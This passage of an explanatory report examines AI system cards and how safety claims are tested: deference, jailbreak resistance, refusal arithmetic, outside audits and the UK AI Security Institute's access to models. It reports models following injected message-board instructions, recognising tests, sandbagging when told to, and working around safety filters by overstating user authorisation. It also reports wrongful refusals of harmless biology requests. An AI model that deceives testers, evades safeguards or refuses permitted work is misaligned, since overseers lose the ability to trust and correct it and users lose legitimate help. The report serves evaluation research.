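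Readers also cannot tell why one decline was acceptable and the other was not. OpenAI's view that alignment is the main safeguard partly explains the difference, since it implies that worse conduct should count for more than worse visibility. If OpenAI had published a threshold, outsiders could have applied the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. A published threshold would also have prevented the kind of argument the company had over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the trigger for a safeguard was undefined.

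### How much weight the tests can bear

Critics doubt that tests of behaviour can support a claim as broad as "the model stays under human control". One reason is that finding no cases in a test doesn't rule out rare ones. In 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged none of Astra's actions at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, or roughly 550 cases in ten million similar tasks. It could be higher still if the monitor missed any cases.

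It is harder to quantify how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. OpenAI ran a trial in which posts on a simulated message board urged agents to act improperly. Among the runs in which a model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52%, the newer GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none. In the replayed coding tasks, stated suspicion of a test appeared in about 2.6% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.8% for Astra. Astra's results are consistent with either real improvement or better recognition of tests.

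When OpenAI left out every replayed task in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol expressed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the view that the improvement is real, although suspicion that the models never wrote down could still have affected the result.

The stronger reply is that the tests find faults that developers can then fix. OpenAI built the planted-target test after its models attacked Hugging Face, and the next model no longer went after the planted target, even without any training aimed at that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts faults found by outside testing, including unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs. A test that can't prove a model safe can still be worth running, because a failure reveals a problem even if a pass would be uninformative.

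Both sides can be right because they are judging different claims. The evidence supports the claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in these settings. It gives much weaker support to an absolute claim, such as Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 poses a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same rating for Mythos 5.2, but writes that Anthropic's marginal risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", even if most of the resulting decisions are good.

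Anthropic bases that rating on more than behavioural tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic describes each argument alone as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the four together as making it "very unlikely". The report also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if the models were misaligned.

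Combining arguments like this works best when they can't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, the current alignment assessment would be less reliable, and so would any experience with earlier models that came from similar tests. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is the system being assessed, so its agreement adds little independent support.

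## What system cards test about resistance to misuse

A model that followed every instruction would help a user plan an attack, so developers test resistance to misuse separately from deference. They use two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards removed, while safeguard tests measure whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful requests.

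### Twelve successful attacks with the safeguards off

A recent British result shows why the two have to be kept separate. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, reviewed its security design and deliberately planted no way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

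Thesis9 also points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. For misuse resistance, the more important condition is that the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the score of 12 out of 12 doesn't measure how many such attacks OpenAI's public safeguards would stop.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on producing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real. It reports that Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. The model's skill was presumably the same in both cases, and only the permissions changed.

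Testing without safeguards is still the right way to find out how many safeguards a model needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels by what a model could do "without additional mitigations". According to Constantin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. The advice is sensible even if OpenAI's safeguards work well, because another developer's model may reach the same level with weaker safeguards.

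A model with a perfect score on one network may still fail to break into other systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category.

### How testers measure safeguards

OpenAI describes layers of protection against the use of its models for hacking: refusals trained into the model, filters that screen conversations, and later detection of abusive accounts. A safeguard test can cover one layer or the whole system, so the same model can have several scores.

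The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. OpenAI often reports a broader measure, the share of responses that break none of its rules, which also counts harmless partial answers. On OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, the model alone scored 99.8%, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers also count wrongful refusals. OpenAI says in the card's opening summary that Astra improved on both unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals. Its general tests support that, but OpenAI acknowledges later in the card that Astra did slightly worse in biology, wrongly refusing about 2.2% of harmless requests compared with Sol's 1.1%.

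Jailbreaks are attempts to get round a model's refusals, and testers report the share that succeed or the share that the model resists. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Astra resisted 91.5% of the prompts about hacking (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for Sol. On one set of biology prompts, Astra resisted 97.3% and Sol 5.8%, but this gap exaggerates the progress because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

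Developers may also report how many hours experts spent trying to break the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Hours measure only effort, so readers also need to know what the experts found. OpenAI says one part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip. The attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't see. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, also with special access, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The outside companies' results alone would make the safeguards look more effective than they were.

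Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure is important because this technique had prompted US export controls, but it doesn't cover other techniques or measure how often the filter blocks harmless messages.

Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the model's safeguards sometimes did this, and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. By August it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

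### What a 99% refusal rate means in practice

Suppose a chatbot receives 500 million messages a day, and one in 10,000 is a request for forbidden help. If the chatbot refuses 99% of those 50,000 requests, it still answers 500 a day.

If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it would block about 5 million of them a day, against 49,500 correct blocks, so roughly 99 of every 100 blocked messages would be harmless. This is why developers come under pressure to loosen filters that seem accurate. It also helps explain why OpenAI filters in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model then examines those before anything is blocked.

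A user who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after about 300. If the company bans the account after five attempts, the chance is 4.9%, unless the user opens another account.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a slightly reworded version too, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But a user who finds wording that works can reuse and share it, and the 99% figure then no longer applies to that user. One of OpenAI's tests accounts for persistence by using an automated attacker that adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

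How much one failure matters depends on the harm. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. At a 1% success rate, getting ten answers would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and monitoring could detect any of them. This reasoning is much less reassuring when a suicidal person is talking to a chatbot, because a single bad answer could be enough to cause harm.

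Layers of safeguards can greatly reduce the failure rate if they fail on different requests. If a model resists 91.5% of attacks and a filter catches 90% of the rest, only 0.85% get through. The rate could stay close to 8.5% if the same prompts get past both. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the complete system can show whether that worked.

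### The main claims by domain

The table covers models from different generations. OpenAI's rows are about GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's come from its cards for Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Google's row is about the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, has summarised that model's card. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI.

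| Domain | Claim | Test | Number | Who ran it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Astra responds safely to severe biology requests | Model alone, without filters | 99.8%; Sol 94.3% | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| | Astra refuses harmful biology requests | Model with safeguards | 82.9%; Sol 66.2% | SecureBio | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| | Astra resists severe biology jailbreaks | Prompts written to defeat older models | 98.2%; Sol 10.3% | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
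| Cyberattacks | Astra resists hacking jailbreaks | Prompts written to defeat older models | 91.5%; Sol 59.0% | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| | Fable 5's cyber safeguards are very hard to break | Several tests | "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" | Anthropic | The company's opinion, based on tests |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the critical level | Capability test | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level | Google | Verifiable, with a capability threshold |
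| | Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits | Capability test | A reduction | Moonshot | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| Self-harm | Astra handles these conversations more safely than Sol | Long conversations with simulated users | Better than Sol | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| | Fable 5 got worse in some of these conversations | User-wellbeing tests | "some regressions" | Anthropic | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
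| Other harmful content | Astra resists jailbreaks about severe violence | Prompts written to defeat older models | 98.3%; Sol 48.3% | OpenAI | Verifiable, without a pass mark |
| | Opus 5.5 refuses malicious requests less often than other models | Coding and computer-use agent, without the product's extra safeguards | Lowest of the models tested | Anthropic | Verifiable, without a pass mark |

SecureBio measured a lower biology refusal rate for Astra than OpenAI did (82.9% against 99.8%), even though SecureBio tested the model with safeguards on and OpenAI tested it without its filters. The most likely explanation is that the two disagree about which requests should be refused, or that SecureBio's list contained more borderline cases. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers it counted as non-refusals varied a lot in risk. Both found that Astra blocks more harmless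 biology requests than Sol. In SecureBio's test, the share was 4.7% for Astra and 1% for Sol.

Developers usually test self-harm alongside other harmful content, though it is an awkward fit for misuse because the person at risk is often the user. Anthropic says it largely dealt with Fable 5's regressions by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site. That may work well there, but it would not by itself protect people who use the model through another company's product, where that company writes the system prompt.

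Google's published evidence is more scattered. Google DeepMind refers readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to content-safety testing.

### When anyone can download the model

Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone who runs a copy can retrain it or leave out Moonshot's filters. Refusal rates, like measures of deference, therefore describe only the unmodified model, and a filter's error rate describes only the services that use that filter.

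Capability tests remain more informative than refusal tests after release, because they measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Moonshot's attempt to reduce the model's ability to write exploits is therefore more relevant than a high refusal score would be. Further training might restore some of that ability, so a convincing test would include a serious attempt to restore it.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

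Safeguards can also distort capability tests. If a model refuses to answer a question about laboratory work, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. In four tests of whether Astra could help a novice with a known biological threat, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success.

This guards against underestimating a dangerous ability. Otherwise, a model that refused every question would score zero, and the developer might decide it needed few safeguards. Someone who later got past the refusals could then use abilities the developer had not prepared for.

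The table shows how much the choice matters. The last column excludes refused questions and is calculated from the two scores that OpenAI published.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
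| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

In the third test, Astra got 38 of 60 questions right, refused or partly declined 16, and got 6 wrong. It needed 10 of those 16 to reach the 80% threshold. If it had guessed at random among the four options, it would have got about four right and scored about 70%. How refusals are scored therefore determines whether Astra crossed two thresholds or three. This probably didn't affect the final rating, because OpenAI treats the "High" rating as a precaution and had already given it to Sol.

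The drawback of this adjustment is that better safety training raises the capability score. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in its scores mostly to those refusals. Comparing adjusted scores across generations would therefore make a model look more dangerous when it had mainly become more cautious. The unadjusted scores have the opposite bias, which is a good reason to publish both, as OpenAI did.

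Other methods also have weaknesses. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on them. That may be wrong if the most sensitive questions are also the hardest. To test more advanced biological abilities, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, trained not to refuse. In principle this avoids the problem of refusals, but on one protein test the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. OpenAI compared the higher score with its threshold of 0.60.

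When told to, Astra could deliberately give wrong answers without a monitor noticing. None of these methods catches such answers, because they look the same as the answers a model gives when it doesn't know the right one.

### Many tests, few pass marks

OpenAI describes more than ten tests of how Astra handles harmful requests, more than it describes for honesty or deference. This is partly because a tester can write a thousand harmful requests and have another model judge the answers, while tests of honesty and deference take much more work to set up.

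The law also encourages developers to test resistance to misuse. The EU's Code of Practice requires adversarial tests of the safeguards that a developer relies on, and California's SB 53 lists help with weapons among its catastrophic risks. Developers also have a commercial reason to measure bad refusals, because customers notice them immediately, while an agent that exceeds its permissions may go unnoticed for weeks.

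More testing has not produced clear standards for passing. The thresholds developers set in advance mostly apply to capability, as in the table of biology tests, and a developer whose model crosses one must add safeguards. How well those safeguards must work is much less clear. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra based on a confidential report, and that the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. Its public explanation gives no minimum refusal rate and no maximum success rate for jailbreaks. China's filing rules are the exception, requiring models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5% of those they should answer.

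A fixed refusal rate should be treated with caution, because a developer that kept the same prompts for years could train its model to score perfectly on them. A better measure might use the severity criteria that OpenAI gave its four outside companies, which cover first how many kinds of forbidden request a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much of the model's ability remains when someone uses it. Anthropic also grades jailbreaks by severity, and reported finding none of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

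Such criteria become a pass mark only if the developer publishes the figures before testing. A hypothetical standard might read: "Outside experts must spend at least 2,000 hours on the complete system without finding a jailbreak that works on more than half of our forbidden categories and preserves more than half of the model's benchmark score." The attackers could change their methods with every release while the standard stayed the same. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for its new biology capability tests, and said the thresholds were difficult to set. It could ask a similar group how strong the safeguards should be.

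## What outsiders found when they checked published claims

Developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Moshood, Bolante and two colleagues at Oregon State University tested safety claims from the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which now have successors. They treated each claim like a line in a software specification and looked for prompts that would make the model violate it.

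Outsiders identified 56 claims but could test only nine of them against the answers they found. Those answers contradicted six of the nine, though most of the contradictions come from a single answer.

### From a sentence in a card to a test

The study covered three domains: mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. A program picked relevant sections from the tables of contents and extracted 178 candidate statements. It missed five of the 15 sections that people judged relevant, but none of those five contained a claim usable in the final test.

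Three researchers then read every candidate and applied a fixed list of rules. They counted a statement as a claim if it said that the model has some property or described how the company trained it. They excluded plans for the future, example prompts, advice to users and descriptions of how a benchmark works. The researchers agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

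To decide whether an outsider could test a claim by prompting the model, the researchers asked four questions in order and stopped at the first "yes".

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does the claim describe one component, such as a filter, apart from the rest of the system? | Not testable |
| Does it describe internal behaviour or a testing process that users cannot observe? | Not testable |
| Does it contain a measurable rate? | Testable |
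| Could a prompt objectively confirm or contradict it? | Testable; if not, untestable |

Twenty of Anthropic's 31 claims could be tested by prompting, but only nine of OpenAI's 25 could. Of the 27 untestable claims, six failed on the first question, 18 on the second and three on the last.

"Testable" in this sense differs from "verifiable", which means that the filing describes a test of the claim. Anthropic's reading of evaluation awareness from a model's internal states is verifiable, but nobody could reproduce it from a chat window. If a filing says that a model refuses requests for self-harm advice without describing a test, the claim is not verifiable, but anyone with an account can check it.

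Moshood and colleagues took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 unsafe requests, and kept 97 that fitted the three domains. A prompt had to be relevant to what the claim said, not just to its topic. Twelve of the 29 testable claims had no suitable prompt, so even a perfect score on these prompts would be no evidence for those claims.

In the last step, the researchers judged whether a refusal would support the claim. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote, for example, that its models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", a harmful answer would support the claim instead. The researchers agreed with each other least on this step, with an agreement score of 0.46.

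| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements | 178 |
| Safety claims | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
| With at least one suitable benchmark prompt | 17 |
| Where a harmful answer would also count against the claim | 9 |
| Contradicted by at least one answer | 6 |

### 312 alarms, 19 failures

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. A program then reworded the prompts by swapping in synonyms, adding or deleting a modifier, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person", or replacing one social group with another. A request to make "an anonymous death menace", for instance, became a request to create an anonymous death threat. The program had no access to the models' answers, so its 1,836 variants are closer to the way different users might phrase the same request than to a determined jailbreak.

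Three language models trained to judge safety labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and the majority label counted. By this measure, there were 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with a variant. The researchers read all 312 and checked whether the variant still requested the same harm. Unless it clearly did not, they also checked whether the answer provided what the variant requested.

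| What the researchers concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The variant no longer asked for the original harm | 159 |
| The answer did not really comply | 94 |
| Unclear, or no agreement | 40 |
| Genuine failure | 19 |

Only 6.1% of the flags were confirmed failures. If all 40 unresolved cases were failures too, the share would still be only 19%.

The researchers had checked a sample of 150 variants and found that 89% kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the flagged cases clearly did. This is probably because models readily answer questions that have become harmless, so those questions collect among the apparent failures. Someone has to read the failures to find this problem, because checking the quality of the question set as a whole would not reveal it.

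Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem either, because a judge that mislabels an answer once will probably mislabel a similar one. When the researchers ran each flagged prompt four more times, the judges again labeled about 80% of the answers as compliant.

The judges' errors change the headline rates a great deal. The table counts only variants of prompts that the model had originally refused.

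| Model | Variants | Failures according to the judges | Failures confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,798 | 126 (7.0%) | 8 (0.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,619 | 186 (11.5%) | 11 (0.7%) |

A critic who relied on the judges would have accused both companies of about 16 times as many failures as the researchers could confirm. Developers who score their tests with language models face the same difficulty, because a judge's mistakes can outnumber real failures when those failures are rare.

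A judge's errors matter less in a comparison between two models if it makes the same errors on both. This is one reason to give more weight to OpenAI's comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol than to the absolute rates. The comparisons could still be biased, because the two models may phrase their answers differently and the judge may be more likely to flag one style.

Judges can also miss failures. Moshood and colleagues did not read the answers that the judges labelled as refusals, so the true number could be higher than 19. A developer could address both problems by having people read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, then publishing how often they agreed with the judge.

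### What the six contradictions rest on

Five of the six contradicted claims are Anthropic's, and two answers from Claude account for all five. Claude's one confirmed failure in mental health and self-harm contradicted four of them, because the prompt was relevant to several claims. A failure in fairness and bias contradicted the fifth. Without the mental-health answer, two claims out of nine would have been contradicted.

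Claude's six other confirmed failures all involved harmful and violent content, and none contradicted its card. Anthropic had made claims in that domain, but only two could be tested by checking whether Claude refused a prompt, and the prompts that produced these failures were not relevant to either.

GPT-5.5 had 11 confirmed failures and Claude had eight, but only one of OpenAI's claims was contradicted. Four of GPT-5.5's failures were in fairness and bias, where the researchers had found no claims in OpenAI's card. A developer can therefore reduce its number of contradicted claims by making fewer claims. Anthropic made 21 claims about mental health and self-harm, which gave the researchers far more to contradict. Failure rates are a better way to compare the two models than counts of contradicted claims, though there were too few failures to rank the models.

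### Whether one bad answer refutes a claim

The paper's main example comes from Anthropic's results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Anthropic wrote in its card that Opus 4.8 sometimes declines to answer questions it has enough information to answer, and that this makes the model less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

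To test this claim, Moshood and colleagues used a SORRY-Bench prompt asking for offensive slurs to use against Black people. Claude refused. Their program also sent a variant asking which slurs "will be used against" Asian Americans. Claude listed some and suggested the list could help with education or content moderation. It did the same in all four repeat runs. The researchers count this as a counterexample.

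The behaviour is real and repeatable, and Anthropic would presumably want to know about it, but it is doubtful that it refutes the claim. In context, Anthropic seems to be describing how Claude's excessive caution affected one benchmark, and a list of slurs in reply to a different kind of question isn't evidence about that. The variant also changed more than the group. The original asked for slurs the user could use, while the variant could be read as asking for a warning about what other people will say.

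The researchers' objection to the wording is stronger. Read alone, "does not produce" sounds like a claim about everything the model writes, which a single answer could disprove. A claim about typical behaviour needs a rate. If Anthropic had claimed that Claude refuses at least 99% of harmful requests, eight confirmed failures in 1,798 variants would be compatible with that, although the variants are not a random sample of user requests. If the claim is only that the model got a certain score on BBQ, challenging it means running BBQ again.

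A developer could avoid the ambiguity by stating the scope of the claim along with the result. A hypothetical version reads: "On BBQ, fewer than 1% of the model's answers relied on a stereotype. We did not test requests for offensive language." That sounds less reassuring than the original, but an outsider would know what to rerun and what the score doesn't cover.

Moshood and colleagues describe the three covered claims that survived as having "no counterexample observed" and are careful not to call them verified.

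### Checks that only read the documents

Other outsiders examined the documents without prompting the models. Khuu and colleagues, whose work Moshood and colleagues summarise, identified 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card and traced them to 22 implicit requirements. A requirement is implicit if the card never states it but the claims make sense only if the developer is trying to meet it. For example, if a card reports how often a model refuses to help with weapons, the implicit requirement is presumably that it should refuse. Khuu and colleagues used diagrams linking claims, evidence and requirements to find requirements that the card covered poorly and claims with gaps in their support. Testing the claims by prompting the models cannot reveal these problems, because it starts from what the developer chose to say.

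Many developers of openly released models say little about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Many of those fields contained only a disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe a test or the conditions under which the model fails. The 75.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share with a tested safety claim, like the count of FDA summaries that mention cybersecurity.

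Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. The amount of safety language in a model card depended mostly on the company. Google's and Meta's cards contained more, and the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained less. Demand from users does not seem to lead developers to write better cards.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 open and closed models. The models lost the most points on deception (148 of 200 possible points, or 74%), hallucination (124 of 200, or 62%) and child safety (116 of 200, or 58%). Two of these three topics concern honesty. The scoring scheme has no item for obeying a stop instruction or accepting correction, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning either.

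Three language models assigned these scores by majority vote, the same method that led Moshood's judges to raise so many false alarms. Deciding whether a document discusses deception is probably easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful. Still, the scores are most useful for showing broad gaps, and a difference of a few points between two companies may mean nothing.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards* (a different project from Dhar and colleagues' *EvalCards*), collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models, covering abilities as well as safety. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 96.5% of results, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the settings for generating answers. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders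 had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Some missing details may be in PDFs and never have reached the database, but anyone rerunning the test would still have to find them.

When several organisations reported a score on the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, so SecureBio and OpenAI's different refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra were not unusual. Different prompts or scoring rules can produce such disagreements without anyone cheating. But because results differ so often, a score from only one source deserves more doubt than the developer's error bars suggest.

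Safety frameworks also scored poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, by way of an earlier paper that shares an author with this one, so a company could fairly object to them. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is on criteria that AI companies can meet.

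All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and many companies said they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment. OpenAI's later dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex is an example.

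| Study | Material | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshood and colleagues | 56 claims in two system cards | Prompted the models; people checked the failures | 6 of 9 refusal claims contradicted |
| Khuu and colleagues | 74 claims in one system card | Traced claims to requirements and evidence | Gaps in both |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 open models | Counted safety terms and policies | 75.2% have safety fields, often without a test |
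| Mamirov and colleagues | Documentation of 50 models | Language models scored completeness | Deception lost the most points |
| Reuel and colleagues | About 102,000 test results | Looked for missing details and second reports | 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs have one reporter |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | People scored 65 criteria | Median of 18% |

Percentages from different rows are not comparable. Anthropic scores 34% in Stelling's study and about 80% in Mamirov's because the first measures its commitments against those of a nuclear operator, while the second is based on whether its documents discuss a list of topics.

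### Where the studies agree

Outsiders in these studies most often could not reach a verdict. Moshood and colleagues contradicted six claims but could not test 27. Reuel and colleagues seldom found enough detail to repeat a test, and Stelling and colleagues often could not say what would count as breaking a promise. Developers' safety documents seem to contain many more claims that outsiders cannot check than claims that outsiders have shown to be false.

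The studies are much more informative about misuse resistance than about deference, which is harder to test through a chat interface. Bench-2-CoP, a 2025 study that sorted benchmark questions by the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, found many questions about hallucination and almost none about loss of control. Filling that gap would require new benchmarks rather than better documentation of existing ones.

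Reading documents more closely also has limits. A company can describe one test in full in a card and leave out five others it ran. Readers can't confirm from the text that the company ran the test as described, or that it tested the version it sells. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about frameworks, noting that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Outsiders need access to more than the company's publications to settle such questions.

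### What outside evaluators can see

Moshood and colleagues could send prompts and read answers, like any paying customer, but they could not switch off a safeguard to find out whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

Evaluators who work with a developer before release can see more. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and that it uses their findings in deciding whether to launch. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low. Another evaluator saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

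Anthropic also writes that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Some of the most important evidence about deference exists only inside the company. Its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester with a few days' access could easily miss behaviour that rare. To check the figure, an evaluator would need the company's logs and some way of finding cases the monitor missed.

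The developer usually decides who gets this access, for how long, and to which version of the model. It also writes the card where most readers learn what the evaluator found. A government body that tests many companies' models and publishes its own reports depends less on any one company, but it still needs access to the model.

### The model that Britain did not get to test

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. In April, the institute had found that an earlier Mythos model was the first to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, so it was well placed to judge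 how much the new model differed.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. It wrote in its launch post that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The post gave no reason for the limit.

A likely reason emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Anthropic may have had little choice over Mythos 5.1. But the British institute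 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Either American officials had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

Some critics blamed the voluntary testing arrangement more than the company. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, told The Next Web that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. On that view, moving the tests to Washington would mean less testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a related British fear that Washington would become the only place where anyone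 reviews frontier models.

The defence that one withheld model might be an exception became harder to make on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not get these models either, though neither company confirmed it. If the report is right, readers of the Opus 5.5 card have no British pre-release result to compare with Anthropic's figures, although they have one for Astra.

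In October the Trump administration withdrew its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He said he was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. But when reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

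## Whether tested behaviour holds outside the test

Early access lets the British institute test a model before release, but the model may still detect the test and behave differently during it. The published result may then be a poor guide to how the model behaves for customers.

### Signs that models recognise tests

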